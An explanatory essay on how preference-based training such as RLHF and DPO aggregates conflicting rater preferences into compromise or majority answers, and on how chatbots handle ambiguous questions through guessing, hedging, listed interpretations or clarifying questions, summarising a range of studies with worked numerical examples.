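*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Raters compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a *reward model*, a network that gives each response y a score r(y), so that the scores predict the raters' choices. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses with high scores.

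Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that response y beats response z is

P(y beats z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of one point raises that to 73%.

The formula treats disagreement as noise. If 60% of raters choose the longer of two answers, the reward model can't distinguish raters who are all unsure from two groups with firm, opposite preferences. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model. It can be the rater's identity, mood or instructions, and here it is the rater's goal.

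Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model fitted to such data ranks responses by their *Borda count*, named after an 18th-century voting rule. A response's Borda count is its average chance of beating the alternatives. The proof is short. Fitting stops when no small change to a score improves the predictions, and with the Bradley–Terry formula this happens when every response's predicted win rate matches its actual one:

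average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y beats z).

The left side rises with r(y), so a response that wins more often must have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace this equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for every response. Real reward models share parameters across responses, and Halpern and colleagues describe cases in which this sharing makes a model give a higher score to a response that every rater considers worse.

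### A winner that nobody ranks first

Suppose raters compare four shortened versions of the manager's audit report. A is a one-page handout, B is the full record without its repetitions, C is a ten-page version, and D is a clumsier ten-page version. Half the raters want a handout and rank them A, C, D, B. The other half want the full record and rank them B, C, D, A. Each rater gets a utility of 1 from their first choice, 0.3 from their second, 0.1 from their third and 0 from their last.

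| Version | Rivals it beats if the rater wants a handout | Rivals it beats if the rater wants the record | Borda count | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (one page) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| B (full record) | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| C (ten pages) | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2/3 | 0.3 |
| D (clumsy ten pages) | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1/3 | 0.1 |

The reward model ranks C first, although no rater does. C is a dominated action, because a coin toss between A and B would give both groups 0.5 on average instead of 0.3. An optimizer that weighed outcomes by the true utilities would never choose it. Training leads to C without averaging any actions, by maximizing a score that no longer reflects how much people like each option.

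C leads only because D is included, so a response that no user should ever receive can determine which one they all get. C wins half the time against A and half the time against B, but everyone prefers it to D, the clumsy version. If the developers remove D, the other three tie at 1/2. If they add a second clumsy version, C's Borda count rises to 3/4 while A and B stay at 1/2.

Such accidents are likely because developers usually sample the candidate responses from a language model, which tends to produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to give less weight to responses with many close neighbors, but someone still has to decide how to measure closeness.

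The last stage of training then exaggerates C's lead. Solving for the scores gives about 0.53 for C, 0 for A and B, and −0.53 for D. RLHF normally maximizes reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model, and the solution multiplies each response's original probability by

exp(β · r(y)),

then rescales. A larger β means a weaker penalty. If the original model produced all four versions equally often, C's share would be 40% at β = 1, 87% at β = 5 and 99% at β = 10.

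### What the comparisons leave out

If C's utility rises from 0.3 to 0.6, each rater still ranks the four versions in the same order and makes the same choices, so the reward model doesn't change. But C is now the best response on average and beats the coin toss, much as leaving both shafts open did. The comparisons alone can't show whether C is a good compromise or a bad one. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from data like these, however many comparisons it has.

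Someone who only slightly prefers A to C will sometimes pick C, so their choices over many comparisons reveal how strong the preference is. Developers lose this information when they pool different people's choices without recording who made them. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that the ranking by average reward cannot be recovered from such pooled choices, even if the probability of each choice varies smoothly with the strength of the preference.

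In one of their examples, 90% of users slightly prefer answer 2, giving it a reward of 1 and answer 1 a reward of 0.5. The other 10% also give answer 1 a reward of 0.5 but find answer 2 offensive and give it −10. Answer 2 wins 56% of the comparisons, so training favors it, although its average reward is −0.1. Answer 2 could win the same 56% if nobody were offended and every user very slightly preferred it.

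Shirali and colleagues mainly study *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a popular method that skips the reward model and fits the language model to the comparisons directly. They show that DPO also follows the Borda count. They illustrate this with three equally common types of user who want summaries of different lengths:

| User type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
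| Wants short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Mildly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries win about 50.3% of their comparisons, while short and long summaries each win about 49.8%, so DPO favors medium. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion". It's a milder failure than the ten-page report, because the third type of user likes medium summaries best and choosing randomly between short and long would suit them less.

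Shirali and colleagues also looked for the effect in Pew Research Center surveys. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four options from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The Borda count put the third option first, although it was the second or third choice of each political group. The average reward was highest for "not at all likely". In 306 of 1,519 questions, changing how often each option appeared in the comparisons could change the Borda ranking, and in 136 it could change the winner. The researchers had to infer the rewards from survey answers using a model of how people choose, so this is evidence about how opinions are distributed rather than about any chatbot.

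### Failing the same minority

If raters compare only two responses, there is no middle option, and the Borda count reduces to a majority vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on user feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. Most students benefit slightly, but those who need the money may never learn how they could afford college.

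Even a modest majority can end up determining nearly all of a model's responses. If 60% of raters prefer one of two responses, its score is 0.41 higher. A model that originally gave both equally often would then give the majority's response 60% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 5 and 98% at β = 10. Halpern and colleagues add that developers often replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model, which removes the minority's votes from the data.

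The result resembles mode collapse in robots. As with the car that always turned right, giving everyone the majority's answer satisfies more people than giving each answer in proportion to its votes. But that comparison counts every failure equally, and a student who misses a grant loses far more than one who skims an irrelevant paragraph. The majority's answer also fails the same people each time, so a low-income student who asks again tomorrow will probably get the same unhelpful answer.

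### How much variety trained models lose

Both outcomes should make a model's responses more alike, and several groups have measured how similar responses are. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave language models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 responses per request from each model. They converted each response to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the lists on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, one model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82.

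Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these figures need a better baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity of responses to unrelated requests, which is naturally low. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared responses that expressed different ideas in reply to the same request, and found that 20% to 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8. Responses in the original data passed that mark two to three times as often, so some repetition remains unexplained. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the responses compared it to a river. They also found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety. Neither group collected human responses for comparison.

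Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much output variety models lose at each stage of post-training. They used Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers published a version from every stage of training, and tested each version on 15 tasks. The table shows how each stage changed the variety of meaning in the outputs, as a percentage of the original model's.

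| Version of Olmo 3 | Imitating example responses | Direct preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Most of the loss of variety came before preference training, when the models were trained to imitate example responses. Think's examples came from only two other models, which probably explains its larger early loss. Preference training was therefore a smaller cause in these models than the theory might suggest, though it still removed nearly a quarter of the original variety in Instruct. Think lost the most variety on questions where a range of perspectives matters, including 78% on PRISM, a set of conversations about contested topics.

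Some of the loss of variety was beneficial. Karouzos and colleagues attribute 62% of the reduction to the removal of wrong answers on one set of programming problems, but only 17% on a test of following precise instructions. In creative writing, the trained models' stories varied much less than the original model's, yet an AI judge preferred them more than 97% of the time.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that, depending on the model and the dataset, responses after training can also be more varied than the human ones they should match. None of these measurements show whether the remaining responses are compromises, majority favorites or simply good answers, because the researchers didn't know what each user wanted.

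### Predicting a range of scores

Some fixes represent the disagreement in the reward model. Siththaranjan and colleagues' *distributional preference learning* predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that something hidden is affecting the raters' choices.

They tested it on a dataset in which half the comparisons came from raters who chose the more helpful response, and half from raters who chose the less harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful response higher for 25% of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. The rate was 52% with the helpfulness data alone and 4% with the harmlessness data alone. The distributional models detected the conflict without labels showing which half each comparison came from. In one version, the responses explained 53% of the variation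 in scores for the mixture, compared with 89% and 77% for the separate halves.

Distributional models that judged each response by the average of its range did worse on jailbreaks than the ordinary model. Judging each response by the bottom 1% of its range instead cut the jailbreak rate to 13% in the better version and barely changed its accuracy on helpfulness. The researchers scored existing responses and didn't train a chatbot this way.

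Such caution is sensible when the worst case is a harmful answer, but it would make the audit report worse. The low end of the range is 0 for both the handout and the full record, and 0.3 for the ten-page version, so the cautious rule also picks the ten-page version.

Another limit of a distributional model, as Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) point out in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, is that it describes each response separately and doesn't record which scores belong to the same person. The handout and the full record have identical ranges of scores, half 1 and half 0. The model therefore can't distinguish sending the handout twice, which pleases one group twice and the other never, from sending one of each, which pleases everybody once.

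### Separate rewards for separate groups

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues propose learning a set of reward functions or policies, at least one of which should suit each hidden group. Their method starts with many random candidates and goes through the recorded comparisons in random order. At each comparison it discards the candidates that predict the wrong winner, unless that would discard them all. An order that begins with "the handout beats the full record" tends to leave candidates that suit people who want handouts, and other orders favor the other group. The method then makes small random changes to the survivors and repeats the process. It doesn't require data on who belongs to which group or how many groups there are.

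In a simulation, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026, *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*) compared one shared reward model with three separate ones. They programmed 60 raters to prefer concise, detailed or technical responses, sorted them into three clusters based on their choices, and trained a model for each cluster. The separate models predicted the raters' choices with 67.9% accuracy, compared with 46.9% for the shared model, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups shrank from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

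This is weak evidence, however. The shared model did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, so it may have been poor for reasons unrelated to mixing the groups. The paper describes a majority crowding out minorities, but each of the three groups had 20 raters, so none was a majority. The data consisted of 971 comparisons on 20 prompts, the reward models were simple logistic regressions, and nobody trained a language model on the results.

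Other methods go further and fit a reward to each person. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes one called *low-rank reward modeling*, which learns a small set of scoring functions that all raters share. Each rater's reward is a weighted sum of the shared scores, with weights specific to that rater. A new user needs only a few weights, which the system can estimate from a few choices. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalization can narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views.

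A personal reward describes a person, whose goals can change from one request to the next. The same manager may want a handout for Thursday's meeting and a full record for the accountants the following week. An assistant with a separate policy for each goal would still have to find out which one applies. Halpern and colleagues list several options, such as showing the user more than one response, selecting a policy based on the user's stated preferences, or choosing one at random.

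### Recording more about the raters

Developers can also collect better data. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that the usual collection methods fail to capture diverse preferences because models give raters such similar responses to choose from. If every candidate is a ten-page version, no rater can choose a handout. The paper introduces a dataset with more varied candidates, in which several raters judge responses to the same prompt and explain their choices.

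Even a small amount of information about the raters helps. Shirali and colleagues show that knowing which pairs of comparisons came from the same person is enough to estimate how much people disagree, and to correct DPO partly for it. With labels from every type of user on every pair, they can recover the average reward exactly. If each type follows the Bradley–Terry formula, then

P(all prefer y) / P(all prefer z) = exp(sum over types of [r(y) − r(z)]),

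so the cases where everyone agrees reveal the total strength of preference on each side. In a test with simulated preferences about length, this raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%, and DPO's from 67.4% to 71.7%.

But the method discards every comparison on which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that any direct method of this kind must do this to find the right policy when there are more than three types. They suggest fitting a reward model for each type and averaging the scores, which uses all the data but takes more compute to train and more memory to store.

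### When one answer has to serve everyone

There is also a case for keeping the middle answer. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count rewards broad acceptability, so it tends to select a response that no group strongly objects to over a polarizing one. Critics reply that this favors bland responses over distinctive ones. Shirali and colleagues accept that developers sometimes need a single policy, because they can't observe the type of user or because a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, leaves open whether training should aim for average utility, the utility of a subgroup or person, or some robust combination.

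Someone who cares about equality might multiply the groups' utilities instead of averaging them, a measure called *Nash welfare*. By this measure, the ten-page report looks fairer than the handout or the full record, because it scores 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and they each score 1 × 0 = 0. A coin toss between the handout and the full record scores higher still, because it gives each group an expected utility of 0.5, and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The ten-page report would be the better default only if both groups valued it at more than 0.5. To find out, the developers would need to ask raters how much they like each version, because rankings don't measure strength of preference.

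A default also does less harm if users can override it. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested whether users still can after training. The researchers trained three language models on everyday dilemmas, always rewarding the same side of a cultural difference such as individualism versus collectivism. The models soon chose that side by default, including on topics missing from the training data. With more training, they lost the ability to answer from the other side when explicitly told to. They usually could no longer even identify which of two answers expressed the other view.

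Users with the other preference then couldn't get what they wanted even by asking for it. The training was deliberately one-sided, so the effect may be smaller in commercial chatbots. Dierking and colleagues also reversed the effect in one of the models with a little extra training in recognizing which answer matched which view. Its success in following instructions from either side rose from near zero to over 90%, while its default stayed largely the same. The similar wording of the two tasks may explain some of that recovery.

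## A chatbot asked a question with several meanings

A chatbot is trained on many people's choices but answers one person at a time. Suppose a user tells it she has a team lunch and a formal awards dinner on Friday and plans to wear dark jeans and a blazer. Then she asks, "Is my outfit appropriate for the event?" The outfit suits the lunch but not the dinner, and nothing she has written shows which one she means.

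### Five replies

*On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, 2024) uses the outfit question, without the lunch and the dinner, to compare ways of replying. The table adapts the paper's categories and adds a vague answer.

| Type | Reply | What it costs her |
|---|---|---|
| Silent commitment | "Yes, jeans and a blazer are fine." | Nothing if she means the lunch. If she means the dinner, she arrives underdressed. |
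| Vague answer | "Jeans and a blazer are a smart choice for many occasions." | She reads a sentence and still doesn't know what to wear. |
| List of answers by reading | "For the lunch, yes. For the dinner, no, because it's formal." | She reads one answer that she doesn't need. |
| Short question | "Do you mean the lunch or the dinner?" | She has to reply and wait. |
| Interrogation | "Which event do you mean? Who will be there? What shoes are you wearing? What color is the blazer? How do you usually dress?" | She answers five questions when one would do. |

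Only the vague answer and the list are hedges, because each covers both events, even though neither voices any doubt.

Herlihy and colleagues define a hedge as a reply with many answers, each conditioned on an uncertain factor. Their definition fits the list but not the vague answer. They count up to three questions as clarifying and more than three as interrogation.

Suppose a correct answer about the right event is worth 10 to the user, a vague answer that tells her nothing is worth 0, and having to read about the other event subtracts 1. The list then scores 9 whichever event she means, so the vague answer is a dominated action. If the chatbot could only guess or be vague, the better choice would depend on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer also scores 0, a coin toss between "yes" and "no" averages 5 and beats the vague answer. If a wrong answer scores −20, because the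 doorman at the dinner would turn her away, the coin toss averages −5 and the vague answer is better.

### How text can blend two meanings

Whether a program blends two meanings in one reply depends partly on how it generates text.

Most language models write one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. For a request x and a reply made of words y₁, y₂ and so on, the probability of the reply is

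p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

A reply tends to follow one reading of the question because each word depends on the words before it. Once the model has written "Yes", words that fit the lunch become more probable and words that fit the dinner become less so.

This protects against garbled sentences but not against vague, coherent ones such as "Jeans and a blazer are a smart choice for many occasions." Training on pooled ratings can make such middle answers more probable, and a model that writes word by word will then produce them fluently.

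Some generators choose several words at once to save time. Gu, Bradbury and colleagues (2017), in *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation*, describe what can go wrong. "Thank you" can become "Danke schön" or "Vielen Dank" in German. If half the training examples use each translation, a program that chooses the two words independently learns these probabilities:

| | Second word "schön" (50%) | Second word "Dank" (50%) |
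|---|---|---|
| First word "Danke" (50%) | Danke schön: 25% | Danke Dank: 25% |
| First word "Vielen" (50%) | Vielen schön: 25% | Vielen Dank: 25% |

Half of its translations are mixtures that no German speaker would use, although it has learned each word's probability correctly. Gu and colleagues compare this to a panel of translators who each supply one word without knowing the others' choices.

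To address this, Gu and colleagues had the program first plan how many German words each English word should produce. But "Danke schön" and "Vielen Dank" have the same plan, two words for "Thank" and none for "you", so planning doesn't separate them. They therefore also trained the program on the output of a word-by-word translator, which always translates a given sentence the same way. This removed much of the conflict from the training data, although the new translations were worse than the originals.

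### Diffusion language models

The problem has returned with *diffusion language models*, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, often more than one at a time. *ParallelBench* (Kang, Galim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that mixes "New York" and "Mexico City" into "New City". *Dependency-Aware Revocable Decoding for Efficient Diffusion Large Language Model Inference* (2026) reports that mixtures such as "Los Diego" are common when these models fill blanks in parallel.

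A mixture can even be the most probable output. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives the example "Harry Wars". Suppose the right title is "Harry Potter" with probability 40%, "Star Wars" with 35% and "Clone Wars" with 25%. The most probable first word is "Harry", at 40%, and the most probable second word is "Wars", at 60%. Choosing the words independently gives "Harry Wars" a probability of 24%, compared with 21% for "Star Wars" and 16% for "Harry Potter".

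Better training can't fully solve this. Kang and colleagues prove that the forward divergence between the true distribution and the model's has a minimum determined only by how strongly the words depend on one another. In the "Danke" example, this minimum is log 2, or about 0.69. The minimum falls to zero if the model fills one blank at a time.

They show the practical effect with lists. Suppose a model must put four names in random order. Even an ideal model that fills all four places at once produces a valid order only 9% of the time, because it usually repeats a name. Filling two places at a time raises this to 38%, and filling one at a time always works. Now suppose the model must replace one randomly chosen name in a list of five. Each name has an 80% chance of staying, so a model that picks the most probable word for every place at once returns the original list. This resembles the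 car that steers straight ahead, because the output is not one of the five correct answers.

Kang and colleagues also tested Mercury, a commercial diffusion model. It reversed lists almost perfectly but failed increasingly often at shuffling them as they got longer. Reversing a list has only one correct answer, while shuffling it has many. Ordinary language models did better at shuffling than at reversing.

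Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Factorization Barrier in Diffusion Language Models*, trace the mixing to how the model outputs words rather than to what it has learned. In their example, a network adding two words to "He is from" produces "San York" when it fills both blanks at once, but "New York" when it fills them one at a time. They added a small component that represents which words go together. When the model had only 64 steps to write each answer, this raised its accuracy on school math problems from 34.0% to 56.4%. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Factorization-Error-Free Discrete Diffusion Language Model via Speculative Decoding*, made each word depend on the preceding ones, which raised scores on four math and coding tests by an average of five percentage points.

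However, *Alpha Diffusion Language Models* (2026) argues that the training objective is a cause too, along with independent word choice. A model that always wrote "Danke" first and "schön" second could choose both words at once and never make a mistake. It would have collapsed to one mode, which is harmless here because either translation thanks the listener.

Most of these mixtures involve different ways to achieve one goal, and most chatbots still write word by word. If a chatbot answers the outfit question with a bad compromise, the cause is more likely to be its choice of what to tell the user than a mismatch between words.

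### What GPT-4 did with incomplete questions

Herlihy and colleagues used a language model to classify a sample of 600 English queries from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The model classified more than 23% as severely underspecified, meaning that a good answer depended on important facts the user hadn't given. For example, one user wrote that a friend barely talked to them anymore and that they didn't know why. People hadn't checked the model's classifications of these queries, so the figure is a rough estimate.

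GPT-4, then one of the best models available, mostly answered such queries directly. It hedged and asked questions more often when more information was missing, but direct answers remained by far the most common response.

Herlihy and colleagues conjecture that this habit comes from the way developers collect ratings. Raters usually compare single replies, so a clarifying question looks unhelpful because its benefit appears only after the user has replied. A long answer that covers every possibility may look thorough to a rater, who is paid to read it, while a user has to search it for the relevant part. A reward model fitted to these ratings would give clarifying questions scores that are too low. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it by training a model on ratings of whole conversations.

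The researchers tested whether different instructions would help. A simulated user wanted a film that met up to four requirements, such as a genre, but revealed only some of them at first. The researchers gave GPT-4 its default instructions, an instruction to ask about at most three important factors, or an instruction to give options for each uncertain factor. They scored each recommended film by the fraction of requirements it met, then averaged the scores of all the films in the reply.

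Replies that began with a question scored nothing in the first turn but scored much higher in the second, especially when the user had revealed little. Lists of conditional options scored lower than direct recommendations. Questions were the shortest replies. Direct answers to the vaguest requests were the longest because GPT-4 padded them with explanations and extra films.

The scoring averaged the options in each reply, which penalized lists. Suppose a reply lists four films for four kinds of viewer, and one film meets all of the user's requirements while the others each meet a quarter. The reply scores 0.44, lower than the 0.5 for a direct reply whose films all meet half the requirements. But a user who can find the right film in the list would prefer the list. Averaging makes sense only if she can't tell which option is meant for her, or picks one at random.

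Under a more flexible instruction to ask questions only if important factors were missing, GPT-4 gave the best recommendations for the vaguest requests, but it often asked more than three questions. The simulated users always answered, whereas real users may give up.

### Models that identify ambiguity but don't ask about it

A chatbot might fail to ask for clarification because it can't tell that a question is ambiguous, or it might recognize the ambiguity and answer anyway. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tried to separate these explanations. They took 1,000 trivia questions, 575 ambiguous and 425 clear, from AmbigQA, a dataset in which many questions have several correct answers. For example, the answer to "Who played Annie?" depends on whether the user means the 1982, 1999 or 2014 film.

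They gave the questions to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba's Qwen family, all of them old by late 2026. In one test, the models judged whether each question was ambiguous. In another, they responded to it, and a separate model checked whether the reply contained an answer, a clarifying question or a refusal.

Most of the models correctly labeled 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions. But when responding to questions, they typically gave an answer more than 95% of the time. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on no more than about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made their answers more accurate, but they asked for clarification even less often. Even passages that list every actress who has played Annie can't show which film the user has in mind.

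The gap is real, but saying the models "knew" which questions were ambiguous overstates what they did. They also labeled many clear questions ambiguous, and a model that called every question ambiguous would score 100% on the ambiguous ones. GPT-4 had the opposite bias and identified at most 27% of the ambiguous questions, so it may have failed to ask partly because it didn't notice the ambiguity. The instruction to answer may also have discouraged clarifying questions.

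Detecting ambiguity remains difficult. In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) had language models generate possible readings of a question and measured how much the readings differed. Their best method scored a randomly chosen ambiguous question higher than a randomly chosen clear one about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Newer models still tend to answer immediately. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on trivia questions, database queries and requests for charts. A simulated user had one intended reading, corrected wrong assumptions and answered relevant questions. Without instructions about ambiguity, both models made 0.8 to 1.2 wrong assumptions per conversation and asked almost no repeated or irrelevant questions.

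The researchers then gave GPT-5.4 different instructions. The table shows the results for trivia questions. A conversation is "clean" if it has no wrong assumptions and no repeated or irrelevant questions.

| Instructions | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Clean conversations | Average length in turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None about ambiguity | 0.81 | 0.12 | 31.8% | 1.9 |
| Ask when the request is ambiguous | 0.28 | 1.83 | 24.6% | 4.2 |
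| Detailed advice on when and what to ask | 0.68 | 0.15 | 39.5% | 2.1 |

An instruction to ask questions cut the model's wrong assumptions by about two thirds, but the model then questioned users repeatedly about the same things. Dutta and colleagues refined their advice to the model by reviewing 600 conversations, and this advice produced the largest number of clean conversations on all three kinds of task. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) had similar trouble with simple instructions. Their models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

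The measured rate of wrong assumptions is probably higher than it would be for real users. Dutta and colleagues turned 1,142 trivia questions into 3,649 test cases, one for each reading. A model that always answered one valid reading and never asked would be right in about 31% of cases, almost exactly GPT-5.4's rate of clean conversations. But real users probably don't mean each reading equally often. If 90% of people who ask about Annie mean the same film, answering about that film serves 90% of them, but the test weights all three readings equally.

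### Silent commitment or vagueness

Together, these studies suggest that on questions with definite answers, chatbots now fail more often by silently choosing one meaning than by being vague. The percentages are imperfect evidence for this. Su and Cardie count a list of several answers as an answer, so some of their 95% may be good hedges. In the tests by Dutta and colleagues, a vague reply could count as a wrong assumption because it leaves the user's preference unmet. But the models also made wrong assumptions in database queries and charts, which leave little room for vagueness.

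Requests for opinions and advice may be different. In *Demands Are All You Need* (2026), a small student study of three inexpensive models, replies to questions such as "Is remote work better than office work?" averaged 1.59 on a 0-to-4 scale of hedged wording. When the prompt demanded a straight answer, the average fell to 0.43. The scale measures voiced doubt, so it doesn't show whether the models were covering several things the user might have meant, such as better for the employee or better for the company. The drop suggests that cautious wording is partly a matter of style that users can change.

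OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. For work that the model can do unsupervised, OpenAI recommends telling it to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them and continue. In the outfit example, it could write, "Assuming you mean the lunch, yes." The model still commits to one meaning, but a user who means the dinner can see the mistake and correct it before Friday.

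### Answers listed by interpretation

A chatbot can list the possible readings of a question, which avoids both making an unstated assumption and asking a round of questions. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained models to do this by pairing each reading with its own answer. In one example, a user asks a film database to show "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget may apply to both genres or only to thrillers, and each reading needs a different query. A single blended query can't serve both readings, but if the model gives two labeled queries, the user can run just the one they need.

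The researchers trained a small version of Qwen3 with reinforcement learning. For ambiguous requests, the reward was *recall*, the share of valid answers that the model listed. For clear requests, it was *precision*, the share of listed answers that were correct. Rewarding only recall would encourage the model to list as many answers as possible, while rewarding only precision would encourage it to list only the safest one. Each training example needed all its valid answers, but nobody had to write out the interpretations.

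After this training, the model listed every valid answer for 74.1% of ambiguous database requests, up from 3.8%. A version of Qwen3 almost sixty times larger reached 18.3% when it was prompted to list interpretations but didn't have the training. On ambiguous questions about a passage of text, the small model's share rose from 45.5% to 61.0%.

Word-by-word generation helps here because each interpretation is based partly on the ones already listed, so the model can avoid repeating them. Saparina and Lapata found that generating several replies separately didn't produce the same range of interpretations.

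Three people judged 172 pairs of interpretations and answers, and in about nine in ten judgments they said the interpretation fitted the answer. The pairs included wrong answers, because users can reject a wrong answer more easily when they can see what it assumes. Sometimes, though, the model's list included a vague entry, with "The question is ambiguous" as the interpretation and "Unknown" as the answer.

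A bigger weakness was listing unnecessary alternatives. On clear questions about a passage, only 41% of the listed answers were correct, about the same as before training. On clear database requests, 75% were correct. Saparina and Lapata argue that extra interpretations are better than a silent mistake when safety is at stake. But if a chatbot regularly adds wrong alternatives to clear everyday questions, users have to work out which answer is right.

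They also report that their model's answers scored 83.0 for similarity in meaning to the correct answers, compared with 75.1 for a system trained to ask clarifying questions. The two systems used different underlying models, so the comparison can't establish that lists are better than questions.

### When a list is worth reading

A labeled list works well when there are few readings, the answers are short and the user can recognize her reading from its label. Using the scores from the outfit example, a list of n answers scores 10 − (n − 1), because each extra answer subtracts 1 point. If having to answer a question subtracts 3 points, asking scores 7 however many readings there are. The list is then better with two or three readings, equal to asking with four, and worse with five or more. If the answers are longer and each extra one subtracts 4 points, asking is already better with two readings.

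Each separate ambiguity also multiplies the number of possible meanings. A user who asks for a chart of sales by region may mean revenue or units, this year or last year, and sales offices or customers' addresses. Covering every combination takes eight charts, but three short questions would identify the one the user wants. Saparina and Lapata limit their lists to about five answers and suggest that clarifying questions may work better beyond that.

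Some ambiguous questions don't need a list of answers. Nahum and colleagues point out that "the tallest building in the world" can mean the one with the highest tip or the one with the highest occupied floor, but both readings may have the same answer. The difference might matter if the user then asks how tall it is. They also mention asking whose face is on the ten-dollar bill. Most people who ask probably mean the American bill, so adding the Canadian and Australian ones would give most users two answers they don't need.

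Developers can set different rules for different tasks. For ambiguous questions, OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* (2025) suggests instructing the model to ask one to three precise questions or present two or three interpretations with labeled assumptions. For web research, it recommends covering all plausible intents without asking, and for interface design, choosing the simplest valid interpretation. A research report can have a section for each reading, but a web page with two competing designs would be unusable.

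### Terms that should stay open

In the cases so far, the user had one meaning in mind, which a chatbot could learn by asking. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) discuss terms with several legitimate meanings and no single correct one. They call it *ambiguity collapse* when a model settles on one meaning and bypasses the deliberation or negotiation through which people would normally decide. They exclude cases where one meaning is clearly correct in context.

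One example is an Iowa school district that had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" under a 2023 law. It used ChatGPT to screen its catalog instead of reviewing every book by hand. Asking the administrator what "sex acts" meant wouldn't have settled the matter, because parents, librarians and courts also had a stake in the term's meaning. The word "appropriate" can raise the same problem when an employer asks a chatbot to write a dress code and the staff disagree about what the word should require.

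Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe three levels of risk. People may lose practice in working out meanings for themselves, as when a tutoring chatbot gives a student one settled meaning for the green light in *The Great Gatsby*. They may also act on a value judgment they haven't noticed, such as a hiring tool's idea of a "qualified" candidate. Across society, many people may adopt the same definition because they consult similar models.

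People and institutions also settle ambiguous terms all the time. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give three reasons to treat models differently. One model can apply the same choice to a vast number of requests, users often take its confident reply as final, and they usually have no procedure for appeal. When a court chooses one meaning of a statute, it publishes its reasons, and a higher court can overrule it.

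They concede that models must often choose a single meaning to be useful, and that doing so is a problem only when it causes one of these harms. Their paper is mainly conceptual and doesn't measure how often the harms occur. A labeled list would make the alternatives visible, but the model would still choose which meanings to include. The school district would also need a way for people to debate the options and challenge its decision.

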